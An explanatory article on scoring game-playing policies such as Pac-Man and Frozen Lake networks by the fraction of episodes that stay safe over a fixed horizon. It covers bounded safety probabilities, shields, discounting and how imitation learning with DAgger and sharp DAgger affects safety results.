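# Measuring a game-playing policy's safety by the fraction of episodes that stay safe over a fixed horizon

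## Games, policies and what counts as a safe episode

The safe fraction measures how safely a computer program plays a game. In Pac-Man, for example, the player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating food pills and avoiding ghosts. A neural network plays many games, each stopped after 300 steps if it is still going, and its safe fraction is the share of those games in which no ghost caught Pac-Man. If Pac-Man escapes the ghosts in 80 games out of 100, the safe fraction is 80%. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) scored Pac-Man networks this way.

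Measuring the fraction of safe episodes requires only running the network in a copy of the game, without access to its inner workings. Interpreting the result requires knowing the rules. A score of 80% against four ghosts that wander at random is not equivalent to 80% against a single ghost that hunts the player. A network that dodges ghosts for 300 steps without eating anything can also score as well as one that clears the maze.

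### Two games as decision processes

Researchers usually describe such games as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of *states*, each describing everything about a situation that matters for what comes next, and a set of *actions* the player can take. It also has *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action, and *rewards*, which are numbers the player collects during the game or at its end. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action.

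Frozen Lake is the smaller of the two games that Chakraborty and colleagues studied. A robot has to cross slippery ice to a target without falling into a hole. The state is the robot's cell on the grid, and the actions are the four compass directions. The robot doesn't always move in the chosen direction. That direction gets a weight of 10 and every other direction gets a weight of 1, except that the reverse of the chosen direction and any direction blocked by a wall get 0. On open ice, the robot therefore moves in the chosen direction with probability 10/12, about 83%, and slides to either side with probability 1/12 each. With a wall on one side, these probabilities are 10/11 and 1/11.

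With these weights, a robot next to a hole can move directly away from it at no risk, because it never slips backwards. If it walks past the hole instead, it has a 1-in-12 chance of falling in.

Chakraborty and colleagues generated their lakes at random on a 10 × 10 grid. Walls fill the border, each inner cell becomes a wall with probability 0.1, and each remaining cell becomes a hole with probability 0.1. The target and the robot's starting cell then take two of the remaining empty cells. The robot wins if it reaches the target and loses if it falls into a hole, and the game is a draw if neither happens within 1,000 steps. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 for anything else, so a loss and a draw earn the same reward. The safe fraction differs between them if falling into a hole is the violation (the event defined in advance as unsafe).

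Other researchers use different versions of Frozen Lake, so a safe fraction means very little unless the version is stated. The common version is in Gymnasium, a widely used software library of test environments. Its ready-made maps measure 4 × 4 or 8 × 8, and the player always starts in the top-left corner. By default, the intended move succeeds only a third of the time, and the player slips to each side a third of the time. The library cuts the game off after 100 steps on the small map and 200 on the large one. It also checks that a randomly generated map has a path to the goal; the recipe above has no such check. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version in which the intended move succeeds with probability 0.95 and falling into a hole gives a reward of −1. A slip can go in any unblocked direction, including backwards, so even moving away from a hole is slightly dangerous.

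The Pac-Man version is a maze on a 9 × 21 grid. *Monte Carlo Tree Search guided by Symbolic Advice for MDPs* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and Raskin, 2020) had already used this maze, with four ghosts and 25 food pills. A state records where Pac-Man and every ghost stand, which pills are left and which way each ghost last moved. There are about 10^16 states, far too many to work through one by one. The ghosts' last moves matter because a ghost cannot reverse. It picks uniformly at random among the other directions open to it, so its next move is uncertain only at a junction.

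Pac-Man wins by eating all the pills and loses by touching a ghost, and a game that reaches 300 steps without either is a draw. Each step subtracts 1 point, each pill adds 10, a win adds 500 and a loss subtracts 500. Eating all 25 pills in 200 steps would score 250 + 500 − 200 = 550 points, while eating 20 pills and surviving to the limit would score 200 − 300 = −100. Both episodes count equally as safe in the safe fraction, because only touching a ghost makes an episode unsafe.

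An *episode* is one run of a game, from its starting state until the game ends or reaches the step limit. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* distinguishes termination, where the game reaches an end such as success or failure, from truncation, where an outside time limit stops it. Older versions of the library, then called OpenAI Gym, sent a single "done" signal for both. An evaluator who counted every "done" without a win as a loss would record every draw as a violation.

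### Players that learn and players that plan

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines how an episode goes. An episode therefore has a definite probability of staying safe for 300 steps, and the safe fraction is an estimate of that probability.

A learned policy is stored in a trained neural network. The Pac-Man network of Chakraborty and colleagues takes the maze as a stack of seven grids: one marks the walls, one the food, one Pac-Man, and the other four the ghosts by their direction of movement. The network outputs a score for each action, and the policy plays the highest-scoring action without looking ahead.

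A planned policy uses a model of the game to work out each move when it is needed. In Frozen Lake, a computer can calculate exactly the best action in every cell. Pac-Man is too big for that, so both Pac-Man studies use an approximate method called Monte Carlo tree search.

The search grows a tree of possible futures from the current state. Each round starts at the root and follows existing branches, favouring actions that have done well so far but giving a bonus to those tried less often. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and estimates its value by playing on from there, usually with random moves, and averaging the results. It then passes that value back up the branch and updates the averages. After a set number of rounds, Pac-Man makes the move with the best estimate, the ghosts move, and the search begins again from the new state. The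 2023 experiments used 40 rounds per move and 20 random continuations for each new position, and the tree reached at most 10 steps into the future. This 10-step limit is the *look-ahead horizon*, which is separate from the *evaluation horizon*, the 300 steps over which an episode counts as safe or unsafe.

Searching like this takes seconds per move, while a network takes milliseconds. This is why people use *imitation learning*, in which a slow expert scores the actions in a large collection of states and a network is trained to reproduce the scores. If the states are made by placing Pac-Man, pills and ghosts at random in the maze, the collection may contain few of the difficult situations that decide a game. An older method called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") instead collects the states that come up while playing simulated games.

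Chakraborty and colleagues refined an earlier method of training a network to imitate an expert. In each round, they let the current network play 4,000 games and compared its scores with the expert's during play. When training a network to imitate safety scores, they kept only the states where the two sets of scores differed by more than 0.2 on at least one action, added these to the training set with the expert's scores, and retrained the network before the next round. The expert can be a complete player or something narrower that only rates how dangerous each move is.

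Something that rates danger can also serve as a *shield*, which keeps a policy from taking actions rated too risky. Shields come from reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial, error and reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described two places to put a shield. It can come before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the policy and replace the chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

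*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to determine which actions a shield should allow in games of chance. For each action, the method computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next *h* steps, assuming the player does everything possible to stay safe afterwards. The shield allows the action if that probability is below a chosen threshold. The computation can ignore anything that doesn't affect safety. In Pac-Man, ignoring the food reduces the number of states from about 10^16 to about 10^7.

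The safety check in the 2023 Pac-Man experiments, which the researchers call "advice", is similar to a shield. Before the search starts, it keeps only the first moves with the best chance of avoiding the ghosts for the next 8 steps. A shield in the strict sense needs the full set of states in advance, whereas advice uses only those reachable from the current position. One difference that matters for safety scores is that advice sets no upper limit on risk, since even the best available move is risky in a bad enough position.

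### The choices behind the number

Anyone who reports a safe fraction has to decide what counts as a violation, how long the episodes run, where they start, how the opponents behave and how many games to play. These questions have no standard answers.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the standard definition of a safety property: whenever play violates it, some finite stretch of play already proves the violation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. "Pac-Man never touches a ghost" and "the player never falls into a hole" are safety properties. "Pac-Man eventually eats all the food" is not, because with no time limit he might still eat it later. A violation can also be a pattern of events rather than a single moment. One gridworld in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the player step on a bomb, provided that it reaches a medic's cell within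 ten steps and is still with a medic one step later.

The fraction of safe episodes also depends on whether winning ends play. In the 9 × 21 maze it does, so a policy that eats the pills quickly spends less time near the ghosts. If play continued after the last pill, even the fastest policy would have to keep dodging them until step 300.

The 300-step limit is mostly a convention, as step limits in games are. Goodall and Belardinelli define safety with no time limit, as the probability that play never breaks the rule. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) ran their own version of Pac-Man for up to 1,000 steps, on a 15 × 19 grid with one ghost. Outside games, the task itself may suggest an evaluation horizon, and Könighofer and colleagues mention the length of a mission and the expected life of a battery. A longer limit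 gives the ghosts more time, so it can lower a policy's chance of a safe episode but never raise it.

Starting states deserve more attention than they get. If every game begins from the same position, the result describes play only from that position. For Frozen Lake, Chakraborty and colleagues drew 1,000 random layouts and played 100 games on each, so their averages mix easy lakes with hard ones. The average fraction of safe games can be high even if the robot nearly always falls into the water on a few layouts.

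Safety also depends on how the ghosts move and how many there are. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues tried random ghosts and a "directional" ghost, which with probability 0.9 takes the step that brings it closest to Pac-Man. The single ghost in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* heads for Pac-Man with probability 0.4. With one ghost and no dead ends, Pac-Man always has a safe move, so a careful enough policy can achieve a perfect score. Several ghosts can close in from both sides and leave no way out, so some of the losses are due to the maze rather than the policy.

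The last choice is how many games to play. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues ran 100 for each set-up. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports the same kind of fraction, which it calls "specification satisfaction probability", from 15 evaluation episodes, with results averaged over three random seeds. One batch of 15 games can produce only 16 scores, spaced almost seven percentage points apart. The paper's safety target for ordinary Pac-Man is 95%, and 14 safe games out of 15 make 93.3%, so a single unsafe game puts a batch below the target.

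## The probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps

The safe fraction varies from one batch of games to the next, but the probability it estimates depends only on the policy, the starting position and the evaluation horizon *H*. In the Pac-Man experiments, *H* = 300.

In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) define this probability for any partly random system that moves in steps. Given a policy, a set of safe states and a horizon *H*, it is the chance that the state is in the safe set at every step from 0 to *H*. Step 0 is the starting position, so an episode has *H* moves but *H* + 1 states to check. If there are several possible starting states, they use the lowest probability among them, whereas the Frozen Lake results in the previous section are averages.

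Many games end before step *H*. Chakraborty and colleagues handle this in Frozen Lake by treating the target and the holes as sinks, which are states the robot can never leave. A robot that reaches the target at step 40 stays there safely until step 1,000, and a robot that falls into a hole stays in an unsafe state. The definition therefore needs no extra rule for games that finish early.

### A formula and a product

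Computer scientists write the condition "no loss within *H* steps" in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Chakraborty and colleagues use a version called probabilistic computation tree logic. In it, ◇<sup>≤H</sup> *loss* means that a loss happens at some step up to *H*. The safety condition is the denial of that:

□<sup>≤H</sup> ¬*loss*

The box means "always", the superscript limits it to the first *H* steps, and ¬ means "not". Without the superscript, the formula would require safety forever.

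This formula is true or false of a single episode. Adding a probability turns it into a claim about a policy. The formula P<sub>≥0.95</sub>(□<sup>≤300</sup> ¬*loss*) is true of a starting state if the policy has at least a 95% chance of avoiding a loss for 300 steps from there. A model checker, a program that tests such formulas against a mathematical description of a system, can calculate the probability exactly if the system is small enough.

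Control engineers have an equivalent form. Abate, Prandini and colleagues (2008), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, were interested in problems such as keeping several rooms within a temperature range when only one heater can run at a time. They give each state an indicator, which is 1 if the state is safe and 0 if it isn't, and multiply the indicators along the episode:

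1<sub>safe</sub>(s<sub>0</sub>) × 1<sub>safe</sub>(s<sub>1</sub>) × … × 1<sub>safe</sub>(s<sub>H</sub>)

The product is 1 if every state is safe and 0 if any state is unsafe. An episode with 299 safe steps and one unsafe step therefore scores 0, the same as an episode with 300 unsafe steps.

The safety probability is the expected value of this product over all the ways the episode could go, and the safe fraction is the product's average over 100 actual games. The logical formula and the product identify the same episodes as safe. Abate, Katoen and colleagues used this connection to apply model checking to control problems. They approximated a continuous system by a finite one, then checked the finite one for the property of staying in the safe set.

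### Calculating it backwards

Listing every possible episode is infeasible even for small games, because the number of episodes grows exponentially with *H*. Working backwards from the last step takes much less computation. Schmid and Lygeros (2022) derive this method step by step in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*.

Let V<sub>k</sub>(s) be the probability of staying safe for *k* more steps from state *s* under the policy. With no steps left, only the present state matters:

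V<sub>0</sub>(s) = 1 if *s* is safe, and 0 otherwise.

To stay safe for *k* + 1 more steps, the player has to be safe now, make one move, and then stay safe for *k* more steps from wherever that move leads. By the Markov property, it doesn't matter how the player got there, so it is enough to take the value of each possible next state, weight it by the probability of landing there, and add up:

V<sub>k+1</sub>(s) = the expected value of V<sub>k</sub> at the next state if *s* is safe, and 0 otherwise.

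After *H* rounds of this, V<sub>H</sub> at the starting state is the safety probability.

A made-up game with three states shows the calculation. The player is in the open, threatened by a ghost, or caught. Under the policy, a player in "open" stays there with probability 0.9 and moves to "threatened" with probability 0.1. A player in "threatened" moves to "open" with probability 0.7, stays there with probability 0.2, and moves to "caught" with probability 0.1. "Caught" is an unsafe sink.

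With one step left, an open player is certain to survive, and a threatened player survives with probability 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. With two steps left, the survival probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 for an open player and 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.88 for a threatened player. With three steps left, it is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.979 for an open player and 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.869 for a threatened player.

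| Steps left | From open | From threatened | From caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 0.869 | 0 |

This example is small enough to check by hand. Starting in the open, the player can lose within three steps in three ways. The player can become threatened at once and lose on the next move (probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), stay open for a step first (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009), or stay threatened for a step before losing (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002). These add up to 0.021, so the probability of staying safe is 1 − 0.021 = 0.979. Abate and colleagues prove that calculating the chance of a violation and subtracting it from 1 always gives the same answer as calculating the chance of safety.

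Multiplying the values in the "open" column gives too low a probability of staying safe. The player is safe at step 1 with probability 1, at step 2 with probability 0.99 and at step 3 with probability 0.979, and the product is about 0.969. A player who loses at step 2 is still caught at step 3, so multiplying counts that loss twice.

The recursion computes the probability of staying safe from every starting state at once, so it has to store a number for each state, which limits the size of game it can handle. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, model checkers can typically handle up to about 10^8 states, far fewer than their Pac-Man maze has. A shield can ignore the food to reduce the number of states, but this doesn't help in measuring a network that takes the food as input, because its moves depend on which pills are left. Researchers therefore play games and count the safe ones. A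 later section covers how accurate this is.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse with it

The share of individual steps that are safe is almost always higher than the fraction of episodes that stay safe. Suppose a policy breaks a rule once in every 300-step game and play continues afterwards. Then 99.7% of its steps are safe, but none of its episodes are. Which measure is more useful depends on whether a single violation is disastrous or minor (see the section on violations that do not end the game).

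Safety with certainty is a much stronger requirement, because even the unluckiest possible run must avoid a violation. In the three-state game, an open player is certain to be safe for one step, but not for two. A model checker can establish this certainty, but 100 safe games can't, because all 100 would usually be safe even if each carried a 0.1% risk of a violation.

The probability of staying safe forever can also be completely different from the probability of staying safe for 300 steps. In the three-state game, the player can always become threatened again, so it is bound to lose eventually and its probability of staying safe forever is 0. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, this probability is above zero only if there is some part of the safe set that the system never leaves once inside, and the probability then equals the chance of reaching that part safely. In Pac-Man, winning puts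 the system in such a part. A policy that dodges ghosts but never finishes the food may have no such part, even if it usually stays safe for 300 steps.

### The best any policy could do

The values so far are for one particular policy. Abate and colleagues use nearly the same recursion to find the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve. At each state and step, the recursion uses the action with the highest expected value of V<sub>k</sub> instead of the action the given policy would take. They call a policy that achieves this maximum from every safe start "maximally safe".

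Chakraborty and colleagues trained a Pac-Man network to imitate safety scores. After five rounds of training, it stayed safe for 300 steps in 58% of games. This figure estimates the network's own safety probability and doesn't, by itself, show how dangerous the maze is. A tree search with exact safety advice stayed safe in 90% of games in the same maze, so most of the network's losses were probably avoidable. The search's losses in the other 10% of games could be due to the maze, the search or both.

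Adding a second option for the threatened player in the three-state game shows how the best policy can behave. The numbers above describe running away. The player can now also wait in a corner, which leaves it threatened with probability 0.92 and caught with probability 0.08. Waiting is a little safer than running for the next step, but it never gets the player back into the open.

With one step left, waiting is better, at 0.92 against 0.9, because there is no future in which being in the open would help. With two steps left, running gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 0.884 if the player waits on the last step, and waiting twice gives only 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.846. So the best policy runs at first and waits at the end. A player who starts in the open with three steps to go can be threatened with two steps left, with one step left, or both, which makes four possible policies:

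| Threatened, two steps left | Threatened, one step left | Safety probability from open over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| run | wait | 0.9812 |
| run | run | 0.9790 |
| wait | wait | 0.9774 |
| wait | run | 0.9738 |

Neither "always run" nor "always wait" reaches the maximum. The player needs to know how much time is left.

Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, point out that the best policy can depend heavily on the horizon, and that usually no single policy is best for every horizon. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that, in the systems they study, a policy can achieve maximum safety using only the step number and the current state, and that remembering earlier moves or choosing at random doesn't make it safer.

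With an unlimited horizon, the time left never changes, so the player no longer needs to track it. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) proves that a player with finitely many actions can then achieve the highest possible safety with a rule based only on the current state, even against an opponent. The number of actions must be finite for this to hold in general. If a player had an endless list of actions, each half as risky as the one before, repeating any one of them would eventually lose, but moving down the list at every step could make the total risk as small as the player liked. This problem doesn't arise in Pac-Man, which has at most four actions.

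The Pac-Man network also can't base its moves on the step number, which isn't part of its input. Chakraborty and colleagues chose to look for such policies because the step limit is arbitrary, and they wanted good play for any limit that is long enough. This seems sensible, since a policy that plays differently at step 299 because the evaluation is about to end would score slightly better without being more useful.

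### Why discounted reward measures something else

Reinforcement learning usually trains a policy to maximise discounted reward. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor such as 0.99 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Giving the player a penalty of 1 for a violation and minimising the discounted penalty is not enough to maximise the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, because discounting amounts to using a different horizon.

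Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) show in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* that discounting is equivalent to ending the process at a random time. If a game continues after each step with probability 0.99, the chance that it is still going at step *t* is 0.99<sup>t</sup>, which is the weight that discounting gives to a penalty at step *t*. Minimising the discounted penalty therefore means maximising the chance of staying safe until a random end. An average length of 300 steps requires a discount factor of about 0.9967. About one game in ten would then end within 30 steps, and one in twenty would last 900 steps or more.

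The probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps and the discounted penalty can rank policies differently. An example from Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues, originally about reaching a state, also applies to avoiding one. On the first route, the player has an 11% chance of a violation at every step. On the second, the chance is 50% at the first step and 10% at every step after that. The first route is safer over any horizon of up to 52 steps, and the second is safer over any longer one. But the discounted penalty is lower on the first route for every discount factor below 1, so minimizing it would lead to the less safe route in a 300-step game. The difference matters little with these numbers, since the chance of surviving even 53 steps is only about 0.2% on either route, but the example shows that adjusting the discount factor does not always fix the problem.

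Giving the player 1 point for every safe step, without discounting, doesn't work either. Chatterjee and colleagues note that this rewards a long average time before the first violation. A policy that always fails at step 299 would score almost the maximum, even though its safety probability is 0. That is about twice the score of a policy that fails immediately in half its games and survives the other half, which has a safety probability of 50%.

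Ordinary rewards add up along an episode, but the probability of staying safe is a product with one factor per step. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, explain why taking logarithms, the usual way to turn a product into a sum, fails here. Each factor is the chance of being safe at that step *given that all the earlier steps were safe*. In the three-state game, the factor for the third step is 0.979 / 0.99, or about 0.989. It depends on how likely a surviving player is to be threatened by then, so it can't be assigned as a reward for being in a particular state.

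Hoshino and Nakahira's solution adds a countdown to the state. The episode ends with no reward at the first violation, and the player earns 1 point if the countdown runs out first. The total reward is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for an unsafe one, so its expected value, without discounting, is the safety probability. The player learns nothing from the rewards until the end of an episode, which makes training slow when the horizon is long. But the countdown also gives the policy the number of steps left, which is the only extra information that the safest play may require.

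## Scoring whole games instead of single decisions

Comparing individual moves takes less work than playing whole games when scoring a network that imitates an expert. The evaluator takes a collection of positions, gets a move from both the network and the expert in each one, and reports how often they agree, which is the network's *accuracy*. Chakraborty and colleagues played whole games anyway, because a network can choose well in almost every position and still fail at the few moments that decide a game.

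In their Frozen Lake example, a learned policy makes the same move as the expert in every cell except one, where it heads into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but it can do far worse than the expert in actual play. A typical 10 × 10 lake has about 50 cells where the robot can stand, so one wrong cell leaves an accuracy of about 98%. If the robot has to pass through that cell, it falls into the hole at least 83% of the time when it gets there, so no more than about 17% of games on that lake stay safe. If the cell is in a corner that the robot never visits, the accuracy is still about 98%, but the mistake has no effect on safety.

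Accuracy can also understate how safe a network is. When the ghosts are far away, every direction may be equally safe, so a network that goes left where the expert went right loses accuracy but is no less safe. Accuracy also measures only agreement with the expert, so if the expert survives 70% of its games, a network that copies it perfectly will also survive 70%.

Small error rates add up over a long game. If every move carries a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, regardless of earlier moves, the probability of surviving 300 moves is 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or about 74%. At 1% per move it is about 5%, and at 0.01% it is about 97%. Two policies with 0.8% and 0.18% chances of a fatal error per move would score 99.2% and 99.8% on single moves, but they would survive about 9% and 58% of 300-move games.

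### Low error and poor results on real robots

Chakraborty and colleagues give no accuracy figures for their Pac-Man networks, so their results don't show how much accuracy and safety diverge in practice. Robotics researchers have done something similar by training a network on recordings of a person operating a robot arm, then measuring how far its actions differ from the person's on recordings not used in training.

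Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared this error with 930 runs on a real arm, which had to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. The type of network with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96% of its runs, the arm never left its resting position. The recordings could not reveal this problem, because the person in them always moved. (These are failures at the task and not violations. An arm that never moves is very safe.)

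Part of this result arises because Cowling measured error over 24 future steps for some networks and 100 for others. But two of the network types were scored over the same 50 steps. With 200 training recordings, their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Nearly all of the difference in success came from runs in which the arm never started.

*WorldToken* (2026), by contrast, compared 50 policies on simulated robot tasks and found that those with lower error generally succeeded more. The rank correlation was −0.98, where −1 would mean that the order by error is the exact reverse of the order by success. So error can separate good policies from bad ones when they differ a lot. The paper cautions that the correlation describes the overall trend, not the order of versions of similar quality. Cowling's results fit this. Within each type of network,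 lower error went with more success, but the number of training recordings tracked success at least as closely. Among networks trained on the same recordings, error did not predict which would do better.

As a remedy, *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) proposes measuring error only in the short stretches of a recording that decide the outcome, such as closing a gripper on a bottle. It points out that most of a recording shows movements with plenty of room for error, such as carrying the bottle through the air, and that these dominate the average. In Pac-Man, the equivalent would be to score only the positions where one direction is much more dangerous than another. This would make accuracy more informative, but somebody would still have to choose the positions, and they might not be the ones the network reaches when it plays.

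### How mistakes compound

An ordinary accuracy test assumes that the test positions resemble the ones the network will face later. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, explain that this assumption fails when the network plays, because its own moves determine which positions come next. After one mistake, it may reach a position the expert would never have reached, where it has few examples to draw on and is more likely to make another mistake.

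They also derived a limit on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the network departs from the expert in a position reached by the expert, and let *T* be the number of steps. If each step can cost at most 1, then

network's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε.

One factor of *T* comes from the network's *T* chances to make its first mistake, and the other from the steps after that mistake, all of which may go wrong too. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the extra cost does grow with the square of *T* in some problems.

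Suppose a network has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step, and after its first mistake every later move is also wrong. It makes an average of about 41 wrong moves in a 300-step game, compared with 0.3 if mistakes did not spread. Doubling the game to 600 steps raises the average to about 149.

The safe fraction behaves differently, because a game can only become unsafe once. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the loss from imitation is at most the range of possible total payoffs times the probability of at least one disagreement in a game. A safe game is worth 1 and an unsafe game is worth 0, so the range is 1.

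The reasoning is easiest to follow with two copies of the same game, one played by the expert and one by the network, with the same luck in both. Until the players first choose different moves, the two games are identical. The results can therefore differ only in games with at least one disagreement, and the probability of that is at most Tε. This gives

network's safety probability ≥ expert's safety probability − Tε.

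The limit on the loss now grows in proportion to *T*, while the earlier limit grew with *T*². The squared term appears only when the evaluator adds up losses across steps, as in counting mistakes or violations.

Even so, the guarantee is weak over 300 steps. If the expert stays safe in 70% of games and the network departs from it on 0.1% of moves, the network is guaranteed to stay safe in at least 40% of games. If the network departs on one move in 300 (99.7% accuracy), the guarantee allows a drop of 100 percentage points, which rules out nothing. To guarantee a safe fraction within 5 points of the expert's, the network could depart at most once in 6,000 moves.

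These figures also hold only if ε is measured on positions from actual play. Accuracy on randomly generated positions does not guarantee safe games, because the 0.1% of positions that a network gets wrong might include a junction that Pac-Man crosses in every game.

Researchers disagree about how much the length of the game matters in practice. Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts at a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and the networks did no worse in longer episodes once total reward was put on a common scale. Their theory assumes that the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, studied simulated walking tasks where the network could not do this, because it saw only the last three observations while the expert had full information. Plain imitation got much worse as they lengthened episodes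 from 50 to 450 steps. They suggest this happens mainly because the network cannot copy the expert, rather than because it has too few examples.

According to *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), imitation from a fixed set of recordings can depend exponentially on the length of the task when the expert's answers contain random errors. The Pac-Man safety network avoids this problem because a model checker calculates its training scores exactly. But it may well have the problem that Song and colleagues describe, because although it sees the whole maze, it is small and may be unable to reproduce the model checker's scores everywhere.

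### Collecting positions from the network's own games

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced, prepares a network for unfamiliar positions by letting it reach them during training. In the first round, the expert plays and a network learns from the expert's moves. In later rounds, the network plays and the expert supplies the move it would make in each position. The method adds these positions to the earlier ones, trains a new network on all of them, and repeats.

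Ross and colleagues measured falls per lap in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A controller trained only on a human driver's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only on expert play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so gave no examples of what to do right next to one.

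The mathematical guarantee for DAgger depends on *u*, the most extra loss that a single wrong move can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The total extra loss is at most uTε, with ε now measured on positions that the network reaches itself. When mistakes are easy to repair, *u* is small, and the total extra loss grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) gives the same reason for using DAgger with programs built on language models.

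For the safe fraction, this theoretical advantage mostly disappears because a step into a ghost cannot be repaired, so *u* is close to 1 and the limit is again about Tε. The better reason to use DAgger here is practical, since it supplies examples of the dangerous positions the network gets into.

Chakraborty and colleagues thought that even this might supply too few of the decisions that matter, because they are rare in ordinary play. Their version, *sharp DAgger*, is the training method from the first section. It keeps only the positions from each round's 4,000 games where the network's score is off by more than 0.2 for at least one action. For the Pac-Man safety network, an action's correct score is the best chance any policy would have of avoiding the ghosts for 8 steps after taking it. The model checker Storm calculates these chances exactly.

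The procedure has no built-in stopping rule, so Chakraborty and colleagues decided when to stop by playing games with each new network. They used whole games both to find training positions and to judge the result.

Generating the data and training the networks took 36 hours on 250 processor cores. The finished network scores a position in about 3 milliseconds, whereas the exact calculation takes about 8 seconds. The researchers estimate that after about 4 million uses, or roughly 40,000 games, the network has saved as much processor time as its training took.

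### How safe the Pac-Man networks became

The full results are in Chakraborty's thesis, *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Advice*. The expert in the table plays a move with the best exact score for the next 8 steps. A later section covers whether any policy could do better than the expert's 70%.

| Policy | Training positions | Games safe for 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp DAgger, round 1 | 32,000 | 9% |
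| Round 2 | 158,000 | 26% |
| Round 3 | 176,000 | 41% |
| Round 4 | 190,000 | 56% |
| Round 5 | 200,000 | 58% |
| Round 6 | 226,000 | 57% |
| Network trained on random positions | 226,000 | 18% |
| Expert | none | 70% |

The results for the last two networks in the table's DAgger series are too close to rank without knowing how many games each figure is based on, an issue discussed in the section on reliable estimates. The gap between the networks at 57% and 18% is much larger, and the number of examples can't explain it because both had 226,000 training positions.

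The results by round also show that which positions the network learned from mattered more than how many there were. Between rounds 2 and 4, the training set grew by 32,000 positions, as many as the first network was trained on, and the safe fraction rose from 26% to 56%. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar pattern in wins when they trained a network to imitate a complete player.

A likely reason is that few random positions are dangerous, so a network can do well on them by rating nearly every move as safe. In a real game, Pac-Man has to survive every dangerous position in 300 steps, and a network trained on few of them will probably fail at some point.

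The comparison supports the procedure as a whole but doesn't show how much each part contributes. The sharp DAgger positions came from the network's own games, and the network had also misjudged them. Ordinary DAgger, which keeps every position from play, might have done nearly as well. So might random positions chosen because the network misjudged them, but Chakraborty doesn't report testing either alternative.

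Sharp DAgger also needs more computation than random sampling to collect the same number of positions. It has to calculate exact scores for positions that it then discards, because the exact score is needed to check whether the network misjudged a position. For the same computing time, the random set could have been larger. The extra positions would have had to help a great deal to close a gap of 39 percentage points, but the experiment doesn't rule that out.

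The results also don't show why the networks stopped improving about 12 points below the expert. The last 26,000 positions brought no gain, possibly because the network was too small to learn more from them. Its architecture, chosen by automatic tuning, had one convolutional layer with six filters, followed by four ordinary layers.

The 0.2 threshold could also be responsible. Suppose the better of two moves has a true survival chance of 0.95 and the network scores it at 0.78, while the worse move has a true chance of 0.65 and the network scores it at 0.80. The network picks the worse move, which lowers the chance of surviving the next 8 steps by 30 percentage points. Neither score is off by more than 0.2, so if the other moves' scores are also close enough, the position never enters the training set. But a position where the network overrates every move by 0.3 does enter it, even though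 the network already picks the right move there. A rule that added a position whenever the network's choice was much more dangerous than the best move would match the purpose better.

How the researchers scaled the scores may also matter. They found that networks generally learned better when they rescaled the scores in each position so that the worst move got 0 and the best got 1. This keeps the order of the moves, which is enough to choose the best one, but removes the size of the differences between them. Survival chances of 99% and 100% become 0 and 1, just as 10% and 90% do. It isn't clear whether they did this for the safety network, since their rule for adding positions compares survival chances directly.

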